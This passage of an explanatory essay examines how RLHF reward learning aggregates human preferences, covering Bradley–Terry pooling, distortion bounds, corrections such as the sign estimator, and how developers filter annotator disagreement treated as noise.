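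The method detected the conflict without being given any information about it. For the version with ten scores, $r^2$ was 0.63 on the helpfulness labels and 0.53 on the harmlessness labels, but 0.41 on the two combined. The corresponding values for the other version were 0.89, 0.77 and 0.53.

The improvement in safety came from judging each answer by a cautious score near the bottom of its predicted range, the level it would fall below only 1% of the time. When the researchers compared average scores instead, both reward models that predicted a spread scored the harmful answer higher more often than the standard model did. Suppose a harmful answer has an average score of 1 and a spread of 1, while a refusal has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its cautious score is −1.33 and the refusal's is 0.03.

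The experiment supports using the method to detect conflicting standards, but it is weaker evidence that the method makes chatbots safe. The researchers created much of the hidden context by relabelling the data, and they scored existing answers without training a chatbot on the new reward models. In the best result, the method made about 22 fewer errors than the standard model on 187 pairs.

Later work has strengthened the theoretical half of the paper. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced the Borda effect in a trained language model, and Halpern and colleagues made the theorem the starting point of their 2026 survey. The jailbreak figures are more dated because they come from a small 2023 model and prompts that had worked on that year's chatbots. They are weak evidence of how much protection the method would add to a current system.

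Caution also has an uncertain effect on people like the poorer students. The formula for $P(a \succ b)$ contains only the sum of the two squared spreads, so comparisons between the grant information and one alternative cannot show which of the two divides people. A cautious developer's chatbot will mention the grant even less if comparisons with other answers lead the model to assign the spread to the grant information, and more if they lead it to assign the spread to the answers that leave the grant out.

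## How strength of preference is lost or recovered

A single choice between two answers doesn't show how strongly an annotator prefers the one they picked. Many choices together can still give some indication, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Someone who barely prefers blunt answers will pick a gentle one almost half the time, while someone who strongly prefers them will rarely do so.

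### What pooled choices reveal

In the case of the 100 people, ninety prefer behaviour A by 0.1 units of utility and ten prefer B by 2. If a developer asks randomly chosen people to pick one, the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that an answer favours A at

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(0.1\,\eta) + 0.1\,\sigma(-2\,\eta)$$

The result depends on the choice sharpness $\eta$.

| $\eta$ | The ninety pick A | The ten pick A | All answers for A | Winner |
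|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 45.0% | 49.7% | B |
| 1 | 52.5% | 11.9% | 48.4% | B |
| 2.2 | 55.5% | 1.2% | 50.1% | A |
| 10 | 73.1% | under 0.1% | 65.8% | A |

At $\eta = 1$, B wins even though ninety people prefer A, so pooled choices agree with the utilitarian sum. The ninety choose almost at random and their answers nearly cancel out, while the ten pick B 88% of the time. At $\eta = 10$, A wins because the ninety pick it much more reliably, while the ten already pick B every time and can't show how much stronger their preference is. The winner changes near $\eta = 2.2$.

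When a person's difference in utility $d$ is small, $\sigma(\eta d)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \eta d/4$. Each person then shifts the pooled share in proportion to how much they care, and the option with the higher average utility wins. For larger differences the curve flattens, so strong preferences have less influence per unit of utility. At $\eta = 1$, a unit of utility among the ninety shifts the pooled share about 1.3 times as much as a unit among the ten, and at $\eta = 10$ about nine times as much.

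A developer can therefore change the winner by cleaning up people's answers before pooling them. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the developer asks each person the same question nine times, then keeps only that person's most frequent answer. If the nine answers are independent, A's share rises from 48.4% to 50.5% and A wins. With more repetitions, A's share approaches 90%. Nine answers give more information than one about how strongly a person holds a preference, but the developer discards that information by reducing them to a single vote.

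Inferring how strongly people prefer an option from how consistently they choose it requires an assumption about $\eta$. Choices depend only on the product of $\eta$ and the gap in utility, so a careless person with a gap of 2 and an $\eta$ of 0.05 is exactly as likely to choose the option they prefer as a careful person with a gap of 0.1 and an $\eta$ of 1. A developer who sets $\eta$ to the same value for everyone therefore gives careful annotators more weight than careless ones whose preferences are equally strong.

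### Different averages behind identical choices

Even if everyone has the same known $\eta$, the pooled frequencies don't determine which option has the higher average utility. Imagine another 100 people, of whom ten prefer A by 5 units and ninety prefer B by about 0.29. At $\eta = 1$, they also choose A 48.4% of the time, but A is now better on the utilitarian sum, by 50 units to about 26. The developer couldn't tell which population had answered by collecting more answers, because these would only measure the 48.4% more precisely.

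Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. The result holds whenever there are at least two options and two types of user, and the chance of choosing an option varies continuously with the gap in utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for people who always pick the option they prefer.

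With more than two options, pooled choices can favor an option that doesn't have the highest average utility, even at $\eta = 1$. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and the medium one has an average of 1. But the medium summary has the highest Borda count because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons.

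Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals when they estimated utilities from American opinion surveys. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, the Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, while average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. In 306 of 1,519 questions, the Borda ranking could change if some options were compared more often than others, and in 136 of those a different option could come first. Average utility doesn't depend on how often options are compared. The researchers inferred the utilities by applying a model of choice to each political group's answers. Their results therefore show that the two rules often disagree, but don't directly measure anyone's welfare.

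### Distortion

Distortion measures how much average utility a rule can lose by relying on comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt the idea from voting theory. Let $\bar U_{\mathcal D}(\pi)$ be the average utility that policy $\pi$ gives a population $\mathcal D$, and let $\pi_f$ be the policy that rule $f$ produces from unlimited comparisons. The distortion of the rule is

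$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal D}\;\frac{\max_{\pi}\bar U_{\mathcal D}(\pi)}{\bar U_{\mathcal D}(\pi_f)}$$

where $\sup$ takes the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 5 means that it may deliver only a fifth of the achievable average. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same $\eta$.

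They prove that some distortion is unavoidable for every rule if each person answers only one question. Their proof uses a population in which a small share $p$ of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value the special option at 0 and everything else at a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. For a suitable $p$, every pair of options splits the answers evenly. The ratio between the average utility of the special option and that of any other is then

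$$\frac{p}{(1-p)\,\varepsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12} \;=\; \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $p$ is about 4.8%. The special option has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of each other option. But the data look the same whichever option is special, so with many options a developer will almost certainly guess wrong. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that the bound still holds if the developer chooses each new question based on earlier answers.

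The middle expression in the formula is a ratio of two slopes. The numerator is how much a unit of utility changes the choices of someone who is nearly indifferent, and the denominator is how much it changes the choices of someone whose preference is as strong as possible. The bound is therefore the factor by which pooled choices can overcount weak preferences relative to strong ones.

If the policy can move freely from its starting point, standard reward learning picks the option with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is at most the square of the lower bound that applies to every rule. The bound can enter twice because Borda compares each option with a random alternative, not directly with the best one.

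| $\eta$ | No rule can guarantee less than | Standard reward learning guarantees at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The exact distortion of standard reward learning is unknown, but for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, which is twice the lower bound that applies to every rule. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard RLHF, achieves the lower figures in the table.

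The same results apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked model could be far less useful to the average user than another model on the list. Under some ways of pairing models, this gap in usefulness has no upper limit, so they are also concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

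These are worst cases, and the loss is smaller in the case of the 100 people. If each person assigns zero utility to the option they like less, A's average utility is 0.09 and B's is 0.2, so a rule that chooses A at $\eta = 10$ loses a factor of 2.2 in average utility. Because this case has a gap of 2, its $\eta$ of 10 is equivalent to 20 on Gölz and colleagues' scale, where the bound for every rule is 10.

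The ratio also depends on the zero point. If everyone valued both behaviours one unit more, nobody would choose differently, but the averages would be 1.09 and 1.2, and the ratio would fall to 1.1. Since choices don't determine a zero point, a distortion of 5 doesn't by itself show how much people would mind the loss.

### When the policy must stay near its starting point

Gölz and colleagues replace RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy with a fixed limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy, and prove that the two approaches lead to the same policies. They compare the trained policy with the best one within the limit. Under this limit, the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with $\eta$.

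Their construction has three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The following numbers fit it at $\eta = 10$. Of every 10,000 people, 9,998 value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, while the other two value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. Almost every comparison in the training data involves $c$, because $a$ and $b$ each make up one in 30,000 of the answers drawn. Both nearly always lose to $c$, but $b$ wins slightly more often because two people strongly prefer it to $c$. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$, even though $a$ would win 73% of direct comparisons with $b$.

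This mistake does harm only if the policy can't produce $c$. Suppose the starting model splits its answers evenly between $a$ and $b$ and is so unlikely to produce $c$ that the limit puts $c$ out of reach. Training then moves almost all the probability to $b$, whose average utility is 0.0002. The policy could have produced $a$, whose average utility is about 0.1, so it achieves about a five-hundredth of the average utility that was possible. Distortion has no upper bound if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently.

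Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also worked on the earlier paper, replied in 2026 with *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the starting model produces. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within fixed limits, and assume that the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in the two distributions is at most $B$. In one representative range of penalty strengths, distortion then grows roughly in proportion to $\eta B$. If the two distributions are the same, it grows in proportion to $\eta$, and no rule can do better by more than a constant factor.

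The two papers are therefore compatible. In the example with $c$, people compare $c$ constantly but the starting model almost never writes it, so $B$ is very large. A developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own answers avoids this mismatch, but one who reuses comparisons of another system's answers may not.

According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF without a mismatch does nearly as well on average as the best possible model. The formal result is weaker, because the bound grows with $\eta$ even without a mismatch. When $\eta$ is 10, no rule that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best average.

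Losses in practice may be much smaller than these bounds. Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated perfectly reliable choices from them. The worst-case bound is infinite in this setting. They used Nash learning to find one policy for everyone and measured its distortion separately in six overlapping groups. The highest distortion averaged 1.28. However, the experiment had less room for large losses than a language model's answers do, because it had only four options and its policies had to stay fairly close to a random choice of coffee.

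### Asking people how much they care

The most direct remedy is to ask for a rating instead of a choice. If the ninety rate A one point above B and the ten rate B twenty points above A, adding up the ratings favours B whatever the value of $\eta$. Ratings identify each person's average utilities if a point means the same to everyone. But some people use the whole scale, others stay near the middle, and people can exaggerate. A common correction is to stretch each person's ratings to cover the full range. With only two options, that would treat everyone's preference as equally strong, and A would win by 90 to 10.

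Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, argue for human scores even when people agree. They treat training as a choice among strategies that a model already has, such as answering directly or checking its work. Suppose that on three questions strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9 each time. If the model can't tell the questions apart, it should use C, which totals 2.7 while A totals 2. But A is best on two questions and C is second best on all three, so a perfectly reliable judge who only compares answers gives A the highest Borda count.

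Zhao and colleagues prove that every method based on comparisons can fail in this way, even with unlimited data and no errors. The possible loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They think this particularly harms careful reasoning, because a judge prefers the shorter answer when a check was unnecessary, even though the habit of checking prevents serious errors elsewhere. Their result is theoretical and does not measure how much scores would improve a trained model.

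Margins are a compromise between choices and ratings. An annotator picks an answer and marks it as slightly or much better, which roughly indicates how strong the preference is. Developers can require a larger difference in score for stronger preferences by replacing $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ in the fit with $\sigma(r_1 - r_2 - m)$, where $m$ is larger for "much better". They can also give stronger preferences more weight. If ninety annotators always mark A as slightly better and ten always mark B as much better, B wins only if "much better" counts more than nine times as much as "slightly better". The developer has to choose the relative weight because the annotators' marks don't supply it.

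### Getting more from each person's choices

A developer can also keep asking for choices but record which answers came from the same person. If people usually repeat their first choice, whether it was A or B, then some people firmly prefer A and others firmly prefer B. If their second answers are unrelated to their first, they are closer to indifferent.

Shirali and colleagues turn this idea into a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $\bar d$ be the average utility gap between two answers and $V$ its variance across people. With $\eta$ set to 1, the pooled share is approximately

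$$\sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ measures how the logistic curve bends. Standard DPO ignores the last term. Anonymous answers can't reveal $V$ to any of the usual estimation methods, but two labelled comparisons per person are enough to estimate it approximately. The developer trains a model to predict how often one person would make both of two choices, then uses it to estimate how much choice probabilities vary between people.

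In a small simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favoured a compromise between the types. The corrected version favoured the two answers with the highest average utility, and strengthening the correction beyond its theoretical value improved the results further.

The approximation works less well when a few people care very strongly. For the 100 people at $\eta = 1$, B's true average lead is 0.11 units. The uncorrected estimate is 0.062, and the correction raises it only to 0.066.

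With two answers per person, a developer also can't tell some populations apart. In Gölz and colleagues' population, where people split evenly on every pair of options, correlations between answers can show that one option is unusual. But reversing everybody's preferences would produce the same correlations, so the developer can't tell whether a few people love the unusual option or a few people hate it. The two cases have opposite average rankings.

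Asking people for the best of three options can distinguish these cases if the chance of choosing an option is proportional to $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is its utility. With $\eta = 10$ and the earlier numbers, people pick the special option 34.4% of the time when a few love it and 33.9% when a few hate it. Detecting such a small difference takes tens of thousands of answers. The developer also has to keep each three-way answer intact, because splitting rankings into pairs and pooling them, as the InstructGPT team did, would show only even splits. Best-of-three questions narrow down the possible populations, but they don't determine average utility in general.

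Response times can reveal how strong a preference is even when choices are almost certain. In a standard psychological model, a person accumulates evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold, and evidence accumulates faster when the gap in utility between the options is larger. With each choice of A recorded as $+1$ and each choice of B as $-1$, the average choice of one person answering repeatedly, divided by their average time, is proportional to the gap. For the 100 people at $\eta = 10$, the model predicts that the ninety take about nine times as long to decide as the ten. Comparing people requires them to have the same threshold and to accumulate evidence equally fast for a given gap. With long answers, the developer would also have to separate deciding time from reading time.

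### Using annotators' identities

If the developer knows every annotator's type, average utility becomes recoverable under the Bradley–Terry model. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one person of each type judges every pair, and the types are equally common. They keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. If $d_u$ is the gap for type $u$, the chance that a unanimous panel favours the first answer is

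$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(d_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(d_u) + \prod_u \sigma(-d_u)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_u d_u\Big)$$

because $\sigma(d_u)/\sigma(-d_u) = e^{d_u}$. The individual gaps add up inside the formula, so the unanimous labels reveal the sum of utilities.

In the 100-person case, a representative panel would have nine members of the majority and one of the minority. At $\eta = 1$, unanimous panels favour B three times as often as A, but only about one panel in 700 is unanimous. At $\eta = 10$, where ordinary pooling chooses A, unanimous panels almost always favour B, the right answer, but only about one panel in 136,000 is unanimous.

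Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly and is certain to find the right policy with enough data must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers methods that evaluate answers only by their probabilities under the new and starting policies.

The researchers tested the approach by relabelling the hh-rlhf comparisons as if three types of user preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Using unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and that of a policy trained directly from 67.4% to 71.7%. They simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed, while the standard method received one choice from a random type. The improvement therefore came from many more simulated judgements as well as from better use of them.

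A less demanding alternative is to fit a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the average to relabel the data. This uses every comparison, including those on which people disagree, but it requires training several models, with enough data for each type. It also depends on grouping people correctly, because a type that mixes strong and weak preferences has the same problem as the whole population.

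Shirali and colleagues give a mathematical reason for averaging the scores. Comparisons don't fix any type's zero point, so a developer could raise all of one type's scores by the same amount. That can change which type appears worst off, but not how the options rank by average score. Among simple ways to combine the scores, only weighted sums have this property. Shirali and colleagues weight each person equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

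### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which changes how the developer fits the reward model and doesn't require labelers' identities or additional questions. Standard fitting adjusts the model to match the share of people who prefer each answer, while the sign estimator adjusts it only to put the answers in the order that most labels support.

This can help because standard fitting gives some people less influence over a reward model's shared parameters. For reward models that add up weighted features, Aouad and colleagues show that standard fitting weights a person's utilities by the average of $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance that the person picks a given answer. Their result assumes that differences in the features follow a normal distribution. A choice made with 50% probability contributes 0.25 to the average and one made with 99% probability contributes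 about 0.01, so the people who care most, or are most certain, have the least influence.

The sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities, but not the size of the gaps between them, if preferences are symmetric around the average. This means that for every person who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. The answer with the higher average utility then wins more than half of the comparisons. Finding the exact best fit is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

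One test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated each one from a real person's survey answers and judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers in total. The sign estimator disagreed with the simulated population's average utility on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard fitting. It also did better than a method that sorted people into types using their identities. The simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator tolerated some departure from its assumption of symmetry. The experiment doesn't show how well it would work with human annotators.

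The case of the 100 people is much less symmetric. Relative to the average, the ninety lean towards A by 0.21 units each and the ten lean towards B by 1.89 units each. With a single pair, the sign estimator chooses whichever option receives more answers, so it chooses B at $\eta = 1$ and A at $\eta = 10$, as standard fitting does.

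## When a weak preference can be treated as noise

An annotator who answers inconsistently may have only a weak preference. Developers usually treat inconsistent answers, and answers that differ from everyone else's, as noise and try to remove them. But "noise" covers several kinds of answers, and removing some of them discards preferences that people really hold.

### Four things developers call noise

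Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to a question about back pain. Answer A suggests stretches and a common painkiller, and answer B suggests heat and a short rest. Eighty-eight annotators choose A and twelve choose B. A developer who keeps only the majority's choice treats all twelve as noise, though they may have had quite different reasons:

- Some slipped. They misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, and would choose A if they looked again.
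- Some were nearly indifferent. They thought the answers were about equally good and happened to pick B.
- Some have a rare but firm preference. Someone who is allergic to the painkiller has no use for answer A.
- Some disagree with the majority about values. They think an assistant should never suggest a drug without sending the user to a doctor, and they would object to many other answers for the same reason.

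A slip carries no information about what anyone prefers, while near-indifference carries a little, because it shows that the person would lose almost nothing either way. The allergic annotator and the people who object on principle have real preferences that most people don't share.

| What happened | If the same person answers again | Who else makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually switches | No pattern |
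| Near-indifference | Switches about half the time | No pattern |
| Rare but firm preference | Repeats the choice | A few people in similar circumstances |
| Disagreement about values | Repeats the choice | People who also agree on related questions |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites evidence that people who manage annotation often treat all low agreement as error. Widespread low agreement more often means that the task is ambiguous or impossible, which retraining the annotators won't fix.

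### Evidence that tells them apart

The simplest test is to ask the same person again. Someone who firmly prefers A but chooses B by mistake 10% of the time will give matching answers 82% of the time, while someone who is indifferent will do so about half the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used this test in a study of chatbots that remember personal details. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer 58.6% of the time when they had first called it slightly better, and 73.9% of the time when they had called it much better. The researchers then dropped the slight preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgements for their reward model.

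The result supports that decision less strongly than it appears to, because it rests on only 29 slight preferences and 46 strong ones. The margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 22 points. Slight preferences also carry some information. Ignoring ties, a person who repeats a choice 58.6% of the time picks the answer they lean towards about 71% of the time. If nine such people lean the same way, a majority will pick that answer about nine times in ten.

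Researchers can also vary the wording of a question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When a request was reworded without changing its meaning, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

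Neither test detects people who understand the question differently but apply their understanding consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every repeat test and still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as a fault in the question, which developers should correct before deciding that the two annotators have different values.

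Comparing groups can help with preferences that persist when people are asked again. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

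That figure doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. If there were no ties and every annotator independently picked the wrong answer about 18% of the time, the groups would contradict each other on about 9% of those pairs by chance. Showing that the groups differ requires finding more disagreement between them than random variation within them would produce.

A more detailed approach is to model each annotator separately. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) started from 483 concepts, such as ammunition, that might make a text unsafe. They then fitted a simple model for each annotator to show which concepts lead that person to call a text unsafe. If the models show that someone reacts to the user's question when the instructions were to judge the chatbot's answer, the problem is a misunderstanding.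 If people from one demographic group consistently give more weight to certain dangers, the cause is more likely a difference in values. The researchers admit that an unclear rule is often hard to distinguish from a conflict of values, because clarifying the rule means choosing between the values.

Annotators can also give reasons for their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each judgement. They then reviewed all the explanations, including their own, and a label counted as an error if its reasons didn't hold up. Reasons can also show that people noticed the same things but judged them differently. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive, and found that 73% of the pairs who disagreed had marked substantially overlapping words. However,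 reasons cost more to collect, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often invent them after the fact.

### How much disagreement is of each kind

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to sort disagreements about chatbot answers by cause. The researchers used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a collection by the chip company Nvidia in which three to five people rated each answer. After setting aside cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read small samples of these pairs and coded the likely causes, allowing several per pair.

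| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

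Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from annotators' errors. The last row of the table refers to mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which some annotators missed or took less seriously than others did. No row covers annotators' own slips. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) nevertheless reports that fewer than 25% of disagreements in the two collections are "pure annotation error", a quantity the coding didn't measure. Zhang and colleagues show that most disagreements have a sensible explanation, but they didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so their study can't show how many annotators would have stood by their choice.

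Ghafouri and colleagues measured stability directly by searching the PRISM dataset for cases where a person had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 57% of these as cases where the person had no real preference, 32% as preferences formed on the spot, 9% as confusion about the task and 2% as genuine but unsettled views. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive.

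These percentages describe large self-contradictions, not annotations in general. The categories also depend partly on the topic. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that a greeting gives people no basis for a preference, so contradictory ratings of greetings fall into the largest category by definition.

Other disagreements disappear when annotators can approve of more than one answer. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a study of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed their own disagreements. Their original answers were identical for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question.

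In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three chatbot answers to 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, and a method that picks one winner would have discarded all but one of them. Chua and colleagues connect this with Malaysia's cultural diversity. For example, the country's independence can defensibly be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when the larger federation formed.

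But participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore shows mainly that people find many answers acceptable. When they are asked to choose only one, their near-indifference can look like disagreement.

No study has yet sorted one large set of preferences into all four kinds of noise. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that disagreement comes mostly from carelessness, but it doesn't show that most disagreement reflects firm convictions.

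### How developers filter preferences

The most common filter is the majority label, which hides how divided people were. Halpern and colleagues point out that it also changes the voting rule to Copeland's. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 labels that combined the annotators' scores for each answer. The model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed and 0.86 when most of them called it a tie.

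When Nvidia built its *HelpSteer2* dataset (2024), it removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. It then dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, though it acknowledged that some of these differences came from personal preference.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgements per pair and kept the three that were closest together. It dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Otherwise it averaged and rounded them, and it left ties out of reward-model training. Suppose five annotators give scores of 1, 1, 2, −3 and −3, where positive numbers favour answer B and negative numbers favour answer A. The average of all five is −0.4, slightly in favour of A. The filter discards the two −3s, which are the strongest preferences, and keeps 1, 1 and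 2. These average 1.33, so the final label favours B.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to say whether their chosen answer was significantly, slightly or only negligibly better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed pairs with similar answers before training the reward model. This filtering probably removes many cases where annotators barely had a preference, but two answers can be almost identical and still differ in a dose or a warning that matters greatly.

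Some filters reduce an answer's influence gradually. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for image generators that gives less weight to a comparison if the model keeps predicting the opposite choice during training, or if its predictions fluctuate. The researchers acknowledge that the comparisons they want to suppress include "valid but niche preferences" as well as mistakes. In their example, 18 of 25 people preferred one picture of a girl who used to be a cat, and the method aims to reduce the influence of the other seven.

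*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a similar filter for AI judges, in which training ignores an answer if two judges strongly disagree about it. By contrast, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for a cultural minority using only the minority's labels that contradict a general reward model, because the other labels add little that is specific to the group. An ordinary noise filter could delete these contradicting labels.

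### The case for filtering

Random slips alone wouldn't change which answer comes first if data were unlimited. Suppose each annotator reports the opposite of their choice with probability $e$. If a share $P$ of people prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, the share who report preferring it is

$$P' = (1-2e)\,P + e$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, this moves every share towards 50% without changing which of two answers has the larger share. The same formula applies to Borda counts, so under ideal conditions a reward model would still rank the answers in the same order.

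Slips do make data less efficient. With $e = 0.2$, the lead of the more popular answer shrinks to 60% of its true size, and a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels to detect a narrow lead. Most datasets have only a few labels per pair, so one slip can reverse the recorded preference, and a large reward model can memorise the error. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues reversed 20% of the labels used to train an image generator, its score on a standard measure of image quality fell from 0.16 to 0.00, which cancelled about half of the gain from training on preferences. Because they reversed labels at random, the experiment shows the harm from slips but provides little evidence about the effect of the seven people with unusual taste in cat pictures.

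*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in the hh-rlhf collection are noise. A share this high almost certainly includes real differences of opinion, since the collection mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides better evidence. Its developers kept a label when two reward models agreed with it and reversed the label when they didn't. People who checked the results agreed with 86% of the decisions to keep a label and 92% of the decisions to reverse one. With an older reward model as the filter, the figures were only 69% and 57%. This is good evidence that automatic filters can find labels most people would reject. But most people would also reject a label that reflects a rare taste, so the check can't distinguish such labels from mistakes.

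Cost is another reason to filter. Asking everyone each question nine times would multiply annotation costs by nine, while deleting doubtful labels costs almost nothing. As a compromise, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of questions and using the results to judge the rest.

They also found that filtering by consistency can change what a system learns about harm. The more consistent half of their annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators may have judged more carefully. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, because their ratings have little room to vary. A filter that favours such people makes the system stricter whether or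 not they are better judges.

Keeping disagreement in the training data sometimes improves the trained system. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and found that training on all the ratings reduced toxic output 53% more than training on majority votes. One study of one kind of behaviour doesn't show that filtering out disagreement usually makes systems worse.

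### Small preferences held by many people

Suppose a million users prefer behaviour A by 0.001 units of utility each, and 100 users prefer behaviour B by 5 units each. On a common scale, the preferences for A sum to 1,000 and those for B sum to 500, so the utilitarian sum favours A. If the developer first deletes every individual preference weaker than 0.01, B wins by 500 to 0. If the developer instead applies the cut-off to the totals, both exceed it and A wins.

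Armstrong's imaginary sorting robot has preferences of 0.001 about where objects lie on the floor, and ignoring them does little harm because only one robot holds them. A developer who applies the same cut-off to a million people can't judge the total effect by looking at one person. Rounding can hide weak preferences too. If a million people lean slightly the same way but must answer in whole steps from "much worse" to "much better", they would all report a tie, and a developer who leaves ties out of training would never learn about the preference they share.

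Some philosophers think that trivial preferences shouldn't outweigh serious ones, no matter how many people hold the trivial ones. But applying a cut-off to the strength of each person's preference is a poor way to implement that view, because it deletes the million preferences even when nobody has a serious preference on the other side. If the 100 users didn't exist, A would be better for a million people and worse for nobody, yet the developer would find no reason in the filtered data to choose it.

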